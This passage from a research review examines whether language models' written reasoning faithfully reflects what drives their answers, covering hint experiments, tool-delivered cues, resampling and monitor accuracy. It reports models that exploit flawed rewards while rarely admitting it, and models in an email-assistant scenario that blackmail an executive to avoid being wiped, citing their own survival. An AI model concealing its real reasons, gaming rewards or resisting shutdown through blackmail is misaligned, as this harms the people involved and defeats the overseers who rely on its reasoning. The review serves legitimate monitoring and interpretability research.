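Jacopin also injected features for a new word at the line break, as in the Haiku experiment, in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. With one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme did not change. The injected features served as a plan in Haiku, but here they only pushed the model to write the word immediately. The method may have encouraged this, since Jacopin chose features by the words they directly promote. The copying test in the table avoids this problem because it uses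 no features.

The choice of feature can also greatly change the size of an effect. In Qwen3-0.6B, one feature for the new rhyme made the target word 3.5 times as likely, and another made it 33,860 times as likely, though the word's probability still stayed below 1%.

Small models may not plan this far ahead, which would fit Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning increases with size. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B are larger than Gemma 3 27B. If a monitor could read a rhyme at the line break and treated it as the cause of the next line's ending, it would be right about Gemma but not about the other two models.

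## Influences that change the answer but are not mentioned

In most studies of faithfulness, researchers put a known cause into the prompt, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. This method needs no access to activations, so it works on any model whose reasoning is visible. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, first found the planned rhyme inside the model and then looked for it in the text.

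### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They biased questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, for example by attributing one of the answers to an authority. As *Lie to Me* recounts, this swayed the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention it. Later versions mostly follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
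2. Ask again with a cue that favours another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer is now C.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor.

The result is the mention rate:

mention rate = (kept cases that mention the cue) / (all kept cases)

This estimates P(M | C), the chance that the text mentions a causal feature, for one cause the experimenters chose. It gives no information about P(C | M), because it doesn't test whether the reasons in the text had any effect.

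In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the experiment on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. With more troubling hints, such as one telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, the rates were 41% and 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

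The researchers then rewarded models in training for picking wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This is worse for monitoring than the first result, because a monitor should catch models exploiting a flawed test. Models do sometimes admit to exploits, and Korbak and colleagues give examples of models writing "Let's hack". Anthropic points out that the quiz questions were easy enough to answer without writing anything down, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to leave out its real reasoning.

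*Lie to Me* repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model mentioned the hint in each case. The share of cases with a mention ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. *Lie to Me* attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of a mention, and possible updates to the model.

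### Naming a cue and relying on it

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in more than one way. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and used a panel of three language models to decide the remaining cases. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

| What the hint said | Mention rate, keywords and panel | Mention rate, Claude Sonnet 4 |
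|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor hint, 883 of 2,034 texts passed only the keyword-and-panel test, and 2 passed only Sonnet's. Texts that name the professor and then argue for C purely on historical grounds could explain this split. Sonnet's test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, since a reader can't tell from a mention of the professor that his opinion decided the answer. The choice of test also changes how models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 on one test and seventh on the other. Young concludes that researchers can't meaningfully compare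 rates from studies that used different classifiers.

Even with the same judge, a model's acknowledgment rate for one cue poorly predicts its rate for another. With Sonnet as the judge, Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 96.4% for the grader hint and 24.2% for the professor hint.

Some of the 10,276 changes may also have been accidental, because each prompt ran only once and any added text can change a close decision. In those cases, it is correct for the chain of thought to omit the hint. A control that replaces the hint with an irrelevant sentence would show how common accidental changes are.

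The final response, which is often all that a user sees, mentions hints much less often than the reasoning before it does. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added to each medical question either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare statement that the option was correct. In the two models whose reasoning was visible, 2% to 19% of the reasoning texts did not mention the cue. Only the response was available for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and it omitted the clinical claim 52% of the time and the bare statement 87% of the time. GPT-5.4 mentioned the bare statement less often even though it was more persuasive, with the model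 choosing the wrong option in 49% of cases after the statement and 21% after the clinical claim.

A model can mention a hint and still follow it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude 4.1 Opus acknowledged a wrong hint on 51 of 100 medical questions, and it followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged it. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed wrong hints about as often but never acknowledged them.

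### Cues that arrive through a tool

An AI agent gets much of its information from tools, such as a search of the user's email, rather than from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, tested whether the source of the information affects what models write. They gave 15 open models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also contained a cue to someone's preference, such as whether they were liberal or conservative. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Some cues summarized the preference, while others required the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

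The researchers looked for more than a mention. The text had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. From this they calculated

stated rate = P(text states the decision | answer follows the preference)

unstated adoption = P(answer follows the preference) × (1 − stated rate)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and the decision to follow it appears in the text of 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without mentioning that decision.

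The stated rate was lower for tool outputs than for user messages in all 15 models. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unstated adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for tool outputs. A second judge from another company gave different absolute rates but the same main pattern.

Changing the system prompt didn't reliably narrow the gap in unstated adoption between tool outputs and user messages. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated adoption rose for user messages. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

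Part of the gap may come from how Gema and colleagues identified answers that followed the preference. An answer counted if it took the preferred side and the model had been noncommittal without the cue. With only two sides, some answers will match the preference by coincidence. If models attend less to tool outputs, coincidences make up a larger share of the matches there, and a text that doesn't mention a decision to follow the cue may be accurate. Answers did follow the preference somewhat less often when it arrived through a tool.

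When GPT-5.6-Luna was used to detect answers that followed a preference, it reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. Access to the reasoning in addition to the answer raised this by no more than 0.02 for cues in user messages and had no detectable effect for cues from tools. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained slightly from the reasoning in both cases.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hints are artificial, and a model may recognize a prompt that contains one as a test without mentioning this in its chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions without hints, such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?", and then asked the same question with the two places swapped. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

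They built 7,400 such pairs and asked each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

In one pair of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to compare the release dates of two films. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 with the films in one order and 23 times out of 25 with the order reversed, and it changed the release date it gave for *Puratchikkaaran* to fit each answer. The likely cause is a tendency to answer yes to questions of this form, but the model's reasoning doesn't mention that tendency.

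An earlier version of the paper reported rates from 3.2%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget, to 19.6%, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A later version gives rates from 0.04% to 13%. Many of the pairs flagged in the earlier version were ambiguous. The area of a city, for example, depends on where one draws its boundary. The later rates are therefore probably more reliable, and they suggest that this kind of contradiction is rare in the best models. They don't measure how often other unstated influences occur, because the test detects only those that produce contradictory answers.

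Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then lead to the answer. The chain of thought would then correctly report the facts that decided the answer, but not why the model recalled those facts and not others. Probes could partly predict the bias before the reasoning began, which is evidence against this explanation, although a successful probe shows only that the bias was predictable, not that the model had already committed to an answer.

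### How small nudges add up

In *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning*, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation for the hint experiments. A reasoning model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to bring up, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. A hint may shift each choice slightly. In their illustration, a sentence supporting some answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without a hint and a 10% chance with one.

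A simple model shows how much such a shift can do. Suppose a text has 40 sentences, each of which either supports the hinted option or doesn't, independently of the others, and the model chooses that option if at least four sentences support it. The number of supporting sentences, X, then follows a binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ (from i = 0 to 3) C(40, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)^(40 − i)

where C(40, i) is the number of ways to choose i sentences out of 40 and q is the chance that a sentence supports the option. With q = 0.05, the model chooses the hinted option 14% of the time. With q = 0.10, it does so 58% of the time. A change of 5 points per sentence has changed the usual answer.

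With the hint, the average number of supporting sentences rises from two to four. About half of those in a hinted text would therefore have been there anyway, but a reader can't tell which half from the wording. Each of them can be a real cause of the answer, so P(C | M) may be high even though the text never mentions the hint. The account explains why the ordinary steps don't reveal the hint, but not why the model doesn't add a sentence saying that the professor's opinion is swaying it.

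Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested the account on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in *Thought Branches*. They chose 40 questions on which a hint attributed to a professor made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, placed each portion after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. Since the hint was gone, any remaining preference for the hinted answer had to come from the transplanted sentences.

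The preference usually grew gradually from sentence to sentence. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, the model might give the wrong answer 10% of the time without a transplant and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences of a hinted text are transplanted. The hint also made the model reconsider less often, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often in hinted texts.

Some of this growth would occur without any hint. Macar and colleagues selected texts that ended in the hinted answer, and the more of any text a model is given, the more likely it is to reach that text's conclusion. The comparison requires texts that reached the same wrong answer without the hint.

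Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that their study also lacks this control. They applied the same method to 40 medical texts from the same model. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the text after a made-up clinical claim, but only 72% of the way through after a bare statement of the answer. A general lack of controls wouldn't easily explain this difference, so how a cue leads to the answer probably depends on the kind of cue. A clinical claim gives the model something to reason about from the start.

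Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the influence that passes through the text from the influence that bypasses it. Let x be a question and c the reasoning the model writes for it, let x_h and c_h be the same with a hint, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. They averaged these differences over many questions:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

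indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

A hint's direct effect is how much the answer changes when the prompt changes but the reasoning stays fixed, and its indirect effect is how much the answer changes when only the reasoning changes. In three small models, the indirect effect of a professor hint was positive on every task, even though the reasoning texts didn't mention the hint. Hints in metadata mostly acted directly. In Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of a metadata hint was negative, meaning that the reasoning pulled the model away from the hinted answer. An unmentioned cue can therefore influence the answer by nudging the sentences in the reasoning, but it can also act directly.

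### What an omission shows

A model's written reasoning can omit a hint for reasons other than concealment. Bogdan and colleagues argue that written reasoning mostly contains what helps a model reach a correct answer, and mentioning a hint such as a professor's opinion rarely helps. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* adds that an answer may have too many influences to write down, and that people also leave things out when they explain their own decisions.

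These arguments weaken any claim that the models are deceptive, which the basic hint experiment can't test. They do less to defend the chain of thought as an explanation. An explanation can leave out minor influences, but the experiment included only cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one, and someone checking the answer would want to know about that change.

Gema and colleagues found that all 15 models stated their decision most often when the user's message spelled out the preference. This counts against another possible explanation for why models omit a cue, which is that the cue is too obvious to mention. If obviousness were the main reason, models would have stated their decision least often when the preference was spelled out.

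Zaman and Srivastava suggest that many texts are incomplete and not unfaithful. They sampled reasoning repeatedly for the same hinted question and measured the chance that at least one of k texts mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with a professor hint, this chance reached about 90% with 16 texts. They take the increase as evidence that the model could report the hint and merely lacked room. But the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever a mention is possible at all:

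P(at least one mention) = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If each text had a mention rate m of 13%, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint, but someone reading a single text would still miss it 87% of the time. The judge was also unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found 31% of the real ones. Extra samples hardly helped the small models with metadata hints, so whether a model can report a cue seems to depend on the kind of cue.

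### Looking for the cue inside the model

A hint is part of the prompt, not an internal feature. To connect the two, researchers have to find out how the model represents the hint and whether that representation affects the answer.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on three small models to identify the hinted option, using only texts that didn't mention the hint. In one test on Qwen3-8B, accuracy at the best layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% at the end. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, the probes could identify the hinted option at the end even when the model hadn't chosen it, so they were detecting more than the final answer.

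A hint could nudge every sentence and still produce the dip in the middle. Boppana and colleagues found that an answer may be readable only at certain tokens, whose positions vary, and a probe trained for the midpoint of every text would miss those. Zaman and Srivastava found some evidence for this with the logit lens. In texts that never used the words "Stanford" or "professor", such words were sometimes among the top five candidates inside the model, especially near the word "answer", after words like "however" and at the start of numbered steps. They selected the places where this happened, so the finding doesn't show how common it is.

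Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to distinguish answers that a hint had changed from answers that merely agreed with it. At the end of the reasoning, the probes did better than GPT-5-nano, which read the whole text. But the probes might not be detecting the hint's influence. By definition, the model without the hint would have rejected the hinted option in the changed cases and chosen it in the others, so a probe that detected doubts about that option would also succeed. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features behind their probes have any causal role.

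Such probes may not work on other questions either. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether probes trained on hinted questions could detect unfaithful reasoning elsewhere. In a Llama model, probes trained on mathematics questions could, but those trained on questions from the logic benchmark LogiQA could not. In a Qwen model, only the probes trained on LogiQA worked, and the effect was weak.

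Mentioning a cue and using it may have partly separate causes inside the model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models towards acknowledging cues. In Gemma 3 12B, this reduced unacknowledged use of all four cues tested, but in two smaller models it reduced it for some cues and increased it for others.

The best causal evidence comes from hiring decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that details such as a company's name and culture could make models favour candidates by race or gender, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. Karvonen and Marks then found directions in the activations that correlated with race and gender, and edited the activations along them while the model ran. This reduced the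 bias to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. Since the edit changed the decisions, these directions are causal features in the sense used here.

Macar and colleagues' work on hiring suggests how such a feature could affect a decision without being mentioned. They gave Qwen3-8B the same résumés under different names. According to Bogdan and colleagues, the implied race and gender affected how often the model wrote that a candidate was "too senior for a mid-level role" and whether it then pointed out the value of seniority. These sentences in turn affected the decision. Each is a plausible reason on its own, and the bias appears only across many texts. Researchers could remove the race and gender directions and count how often "too senior" still appears, to test whether the internal feature affects the decision through these sentences or separately from them.

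## Which written steps affect the answer

The hint experiments start with a known cause and look for it in the text. Researchers can also start with a sentence in the text and measure whether it affects the answer. This gives evidence about P(C | M), the chance that a reason in the text corresponds to a causal feature. The evidence is imperfect because if a feature has already determined the model's answer, a sentence that correctly names that feature may change nothing.

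### Importance as advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow a measure of importance from reinforcement learning. Let s be the prompt plus the reasoning so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, ends with the same final answer as the original text. Q(s, a) is that probability once step a has been added. The advantage of the step is the difference:

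A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

To estimate V(s), the researchers cut the text off at s, let the model finish it N times, and count the matches:

V(s) ≈ (number of continuations that reach the original answer) / N

They used 50 continuations at every step. Adding a step only makes the text longer, so Q for one step equals V for the next, and the same continuations can be used for both.

In a long solution to a competition geometry problem, the model twice checked its work. It first wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and this left the probability of its final answer unchanged. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The model had found a sign error. The two sentences look much alike, although the second names a specific place to look.

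A proportion near 50% estimated from fifty continuations has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the difference between two such proportions has a standard error of about 10. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the probability stays level for a stretch and then jumps, and they pool the continuations within each stretch. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% chance that it moved the probability by more than 10 points. This definition would miss steps that each add only one or two points, though a hint may work through such steps.

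They applied the method to three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, mostly with the models' long-form "thinking" mode switched off. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of all steps in the smallest model and even less with thinking on. In that model's correct solutions with thinking off, self-checks and expressions of doubt were the most likely to be consequential. In its incorrect solutions, the final answer statement was the most likely, so the model often seems to have produced a wrong answer at the very end rather than building up to it.

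### Necessary steps with no advantage

A step can be essential to a calculation and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. The model must evaluate the parts of the expression to get the answer, but it does so on almost every run. Its probability of success is close to 1 before it writes anything, so no step can raise it much.

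With thinking on, the share of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses that were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but every continuation from the first step includes a full new chain of thought, so the model may be solving the problem in the text each time. A high V(s) at the start means the outcome is predictable, but it isn't evidence of early commitment, which concerns what the activations already contain.

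Du and colleagues gave the model 100 anecdotes whose authors, in most people's view, had behaved badly, and asked whether each author was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. With a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong, 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. Here too, the cue made the answer nearly certain in advance, but it could have done so by shaping the reasoning the model wrote on every run.

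### Can a reader spot the steps that matter?

Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could find the consequential steps from the text. Four Qwen models rated the advantage of each step without special training. The best one did better than chance, but it scored only a ninth of the expected maximum on the main benchmarks and a sixth on AMC 23, a competition kept out of the critics' training data. The expected maximum is below 100% because the "true" labels are themselves estimates. The researchers calculated it by ranking steps with half of the continuations and checking the ranking against the other half.

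Next they trained the same four models as critics, on solutions for which the probabilities were known. The table shows what share of the 0.5% of steps each critic ranked highest were consequential. Picking steps at random would give about 2%.

| | Wrong final answer: critics | Wrong final answer: ceiling | Right final answer: critics | Right final answer: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks used in training | 55–60% | 61–62% | 8–16% | 72% |
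| AMC 23 | 55–72% | 61–62% | 18–29% | 56% |

The critics were close to the ceiling for wrong answers and far below it for right ones. Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the statement of the final answer, which is easy to recognize. Mistakes may also be easier to see than good ideas. Even for wrong answers, the critics came close to the ceiling only on their most confident choices. Their precision fell to about half the ceiling when they had to pick the top 2%.

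For a given model, the text so far fully determines V(s), so anyone who has the model can find V(s) by running it, which is how Du and colleagues got their labels. Their conclusion that the text only partly encodes which steps matter is therefore better understood as describing a limit on what one can learn by reading. The result may also be partly due to the small amount of training data, which came from five benchmarks with 30 problems each.

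Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, reached a similar result but defined a step as important if the model can't reach the right answer without it. They started with five reasoning models' correct solutions to problems the models usually got wrong without written reasoning, and cut each solution to the shortest opening section that still led to the right answer. Then they removed sentences one at a time, as long as the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five and might plausibly have written the remaining text.

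Removing sentences in the order set by a measure of influence computed inside the model left 18% to 31% of them at the end. Using an order from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text and judged what mattered, left 31% to 43%. A random order left 22% to 33% and did better than Gemini's order for every model on both benchmarks. It was also nearly as good as the internal measure, and better in one of the ten cases.

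The probes, trained on a model's activations at a sentence, could tell important sentences from removable ones at least 80% of the time, before the model had written anything further. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples and Gemini was given none. Text classifiers trained on labelled examples scored in between, but they were much smaller than the reasoning models.

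Nikankin and colleagues take this as evidence that the text doesn't show which steps are important, but another of their findings suggests that it does. When they gave one model's solutions to a second model to read, probes on the second model's activations predicted how important each step was to the first model about as well as probes on the first model's own activations. The second model had only the text, so the text must contain the information. A language model apparently picks up this information while reading but doesn't report it when asked to judge importance.

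### Eighty human readers

People may use different clues, and Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested readers directly in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. The texts were solutions to grade-school mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. For each target sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again, always choosing the most likely token to remove chance. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each showing four earlier sentences, exactly one of which the target depended on. They also saw how the target would have begun if that sentence had been deleted.

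Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular choice was right about 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen3's, which is below chance, so Qwen3's texts may have misled them.

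An example from the test suggests why. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would instead have started a sentence about what to find first. Many readers would choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

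The restated problem may well have been redundant, because the prompt also gives the length of a sprint. Deleting the filler sentence changed what the model talked about next, but most people look for a different kind of dependence in a solution. Because the model always took the most likely token, a slight change in the probabilities of two nearly tied tokens could have changed the whole sentence. So the experiment shows that people are poor at predicting what steers the next sentence. They may be better at identifying which facts the answer depends on, but the experiment didn't test that.

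### Deleting, replacing and resampling

Whether a step counts as affecting the answer can depend on which of these studies' definitions is used. Suppose a model has to find half the area of a 6 by 8 rectangle and writes "The area is 48" on the way to 24. Deleting that sentence tests whether the information is available elsewhere, since the model can multiply again. Replacing it with "The area is 50" tests how much the model relies on its own text, since it may use the 50 or correct the mistake. Resampling, which cuts the text before the sentence and lets the model continue, tests whether the solution could have gone another way at that point. Here the model will almost always write 48 again, so the sentence doesn't mark such a point.

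von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, carried out replacement on a large scale. They interfered with the reasoning of nine open models at five points, for example by adding a false mathematical fact, garbling a step with random characters, or putting in a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered. After a passage on the American Civil War, one of them wrote that this had nothing to do with its two-digit number and went back to the problem.

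The replaced steps may still have affected the answer despite such recoveries, because the models could have redone the lost work. They often wrote more to make up for the damage, and random text lengthened the rest of the reasoning by over 50% in every model. The researchers had also kept only problems that all nine models could solve, where redoing a step is easiest.

When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, a change meant to be harmless, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other intervention, including false statements. The paraphrases tended to remove expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in normal reasoning, but under 8% did after a paraphrase, and three of the models wrote about 60% less. The comparison is uneven because the paraphrase changed all the text up to that point, while the other interventions changed only one step. Still, the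 finding is a problem for any mapping based on meaning, because two texts that a reader would treat as equivalent led to different results.

Von Recum and colleagues think models recover mainly through doubt. Their test on logic puzzles, in which they added the word "Wait" after the interference, only partly supports this. Adding the word usually helped by three percentage points or less. But when the researchers had replaced a step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic, it raised the share of problems the model mostly solved by up to 20 points.

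### Sentences that set the direction

For resampling, the best-known study is by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. At every sentence S, they cut the text and sampled 100 continuations. They kept those whose first sentence T differed in meaning from S, and compared the resulting answers A′ with the answers A that followed when S stayed in place:

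importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T unlike S) ‖ p(A) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

D_KL[ p ‖ q ] = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

Unlike advantage, this measure doesn't show whether a sentence made the original answer more or less likely. It also becomes unreliable when the model writes nearly the same sentence every time, because there are few different sentences to compare.

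In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Over sentences 6 to 12, the chance of a correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. It then converted the number to 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 bits, found that this conflicted with its earlier answer of 20, and eventually found the reason.

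Forced answers, which Boppana and colleagues used, would not have shown that sentence 13 mattered, because at that point the model had only a plan and none of the results. Across all 20 solutions, calculations looked most important with forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt looked more important with resampling. Both findings can be right, because the calculation produces the answer but usually follows once the model has chosen the plan.

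Bogdan and colleagues also traced links between sentences by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how this changed the model's predictions for each later one. The correlation between these results and those from resampling averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, because resampling includes indirect effects while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct ones. But it is too low to assume that a link found by one method would also be found by the other, so a map of the reasoning depends on the method used.

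### When the model says it anyway

A model may also write a removed idea again a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled each time the idea returned, until it no longer did. The number of rounds this took is the idea's resilience. They could then compare continuations that contained the idea with continuations that never did.

The researchers used this method on a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the assistant that afternoon. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing such sentences completely hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, although a reader would take them for the motive. They were also the least resilient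 type of sentence and stopped reappearing after one to four rounds. Sentences that set out a plan, such as an email threatening exposure, mattered more. Before the researchers corrected for returning content, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

This is good evidence that the stated motive was not decisive in these texts, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a cause inside the model. The prompt describes the threat in detail, and a feature representing that threat could affect the decision or the planning sentences whether or not the model wrote about survival. Macar and colleagues express a similar reservation.

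They also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other texts had almost no effect on average. Sentences that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. As with Kang and colleagues' sums, a study that inserts text that doesn't fit its surroundings may underestimate how much the model relies on what it writes. But a sentence that the model produces in context may contain more than the intended doubt, such as a specific alternative plan, which could explain part of the difference.

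How often a sentence appears with an answer does not show how much it affects that answer. In the résumé experiment, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Taken together, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of a candidate's implied race and gender across eight résumés, though this estimate comes from a regression rather than an intervention.

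### Working memory or description

We can make sense of these findings by treating the text as the model's working memory. In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues distinguish a state from a log. A log records what a process has done, while a state contains what the process needs to continue and could have come from many different computations. Their Catalan-number program needs its earlier numbers to get 42, but those numbers don't explain how it computed 42. The program could also compute two numbers in each round and write down only the second, and its notes would not show that it had computed the first.

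On this view, it is unsurprising that a filler sentence can steer the model or that a paraphrase can hurt its performance. But text that serves as a state can also be an accurate description, as it was when the models in Kudo and colleagues' experiment wrote B = 5 and then used it. The argument shows that text can be useful without describing the computation, but it doesn't show how often useful text does describe it.

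Experiments in which the text is meaningless and still helps go further. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with half a billion parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before each path, the training data contained a record of a standard search algorithm, A*, which always explores next the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

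where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Since every line of such a record follows fixed rules, a program can check whether it is valid.

Models trained on these records found more correct paths than models trained on paths alone, but they sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid record. The researchers then swapped the records between mazes, so that each maze was paired with the record of a search through a different maze. Models trained on the swapped records did about as well as models trained on the original ones, and better on kinds of maze they had not seen in training. Reinforcement learning improved the paths without making the records more valid. The length of a record was also only weakly related to how hard the maze was.

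Irrelevant tokens might help because each one gives the model a little more computation, whatever it contains. But these were small models trained from scratch on a single task, with data in which the record had nothing to do with the maze. A large model learns from human writing, in which the words before a conclusion usually bear on it, so training should favor using them. Valmeekam and colleagues chose small models because nobody can formally check pages of English reasoning or inspect the training data behind most large models. Their result shows that text need not be meaningful to improve the answers, but it is weak evidence about what the text does in DeepSeek-R1.

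Von Recum and colleagues found some evidence in larger models that the text alone carries only part of what the model needs. In one test, they interfered with a model's reasoning about 30% of the way through and had a different model finish it. When QwQ-32B took over from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 97% of the problems most of the time. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it solved 67%, compared with 65% when it continued its own text. The ability to use the earlier reasoning came from the model reading it, although so early in a solution, that reasoning may have contained little to use.

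### Kinds of step in the activations

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, found that the activations at a step are closely connected to what the step appears to be. One might not expect this if the words were an arbitrary code, like the shifted Catalan numbers. They used GPT-5 to sort passages of mathematical reasoning into eight operations, including recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts, deduction and arithmetic. Its labels matched the majority view of human annotators in 76% of a sample of 84.

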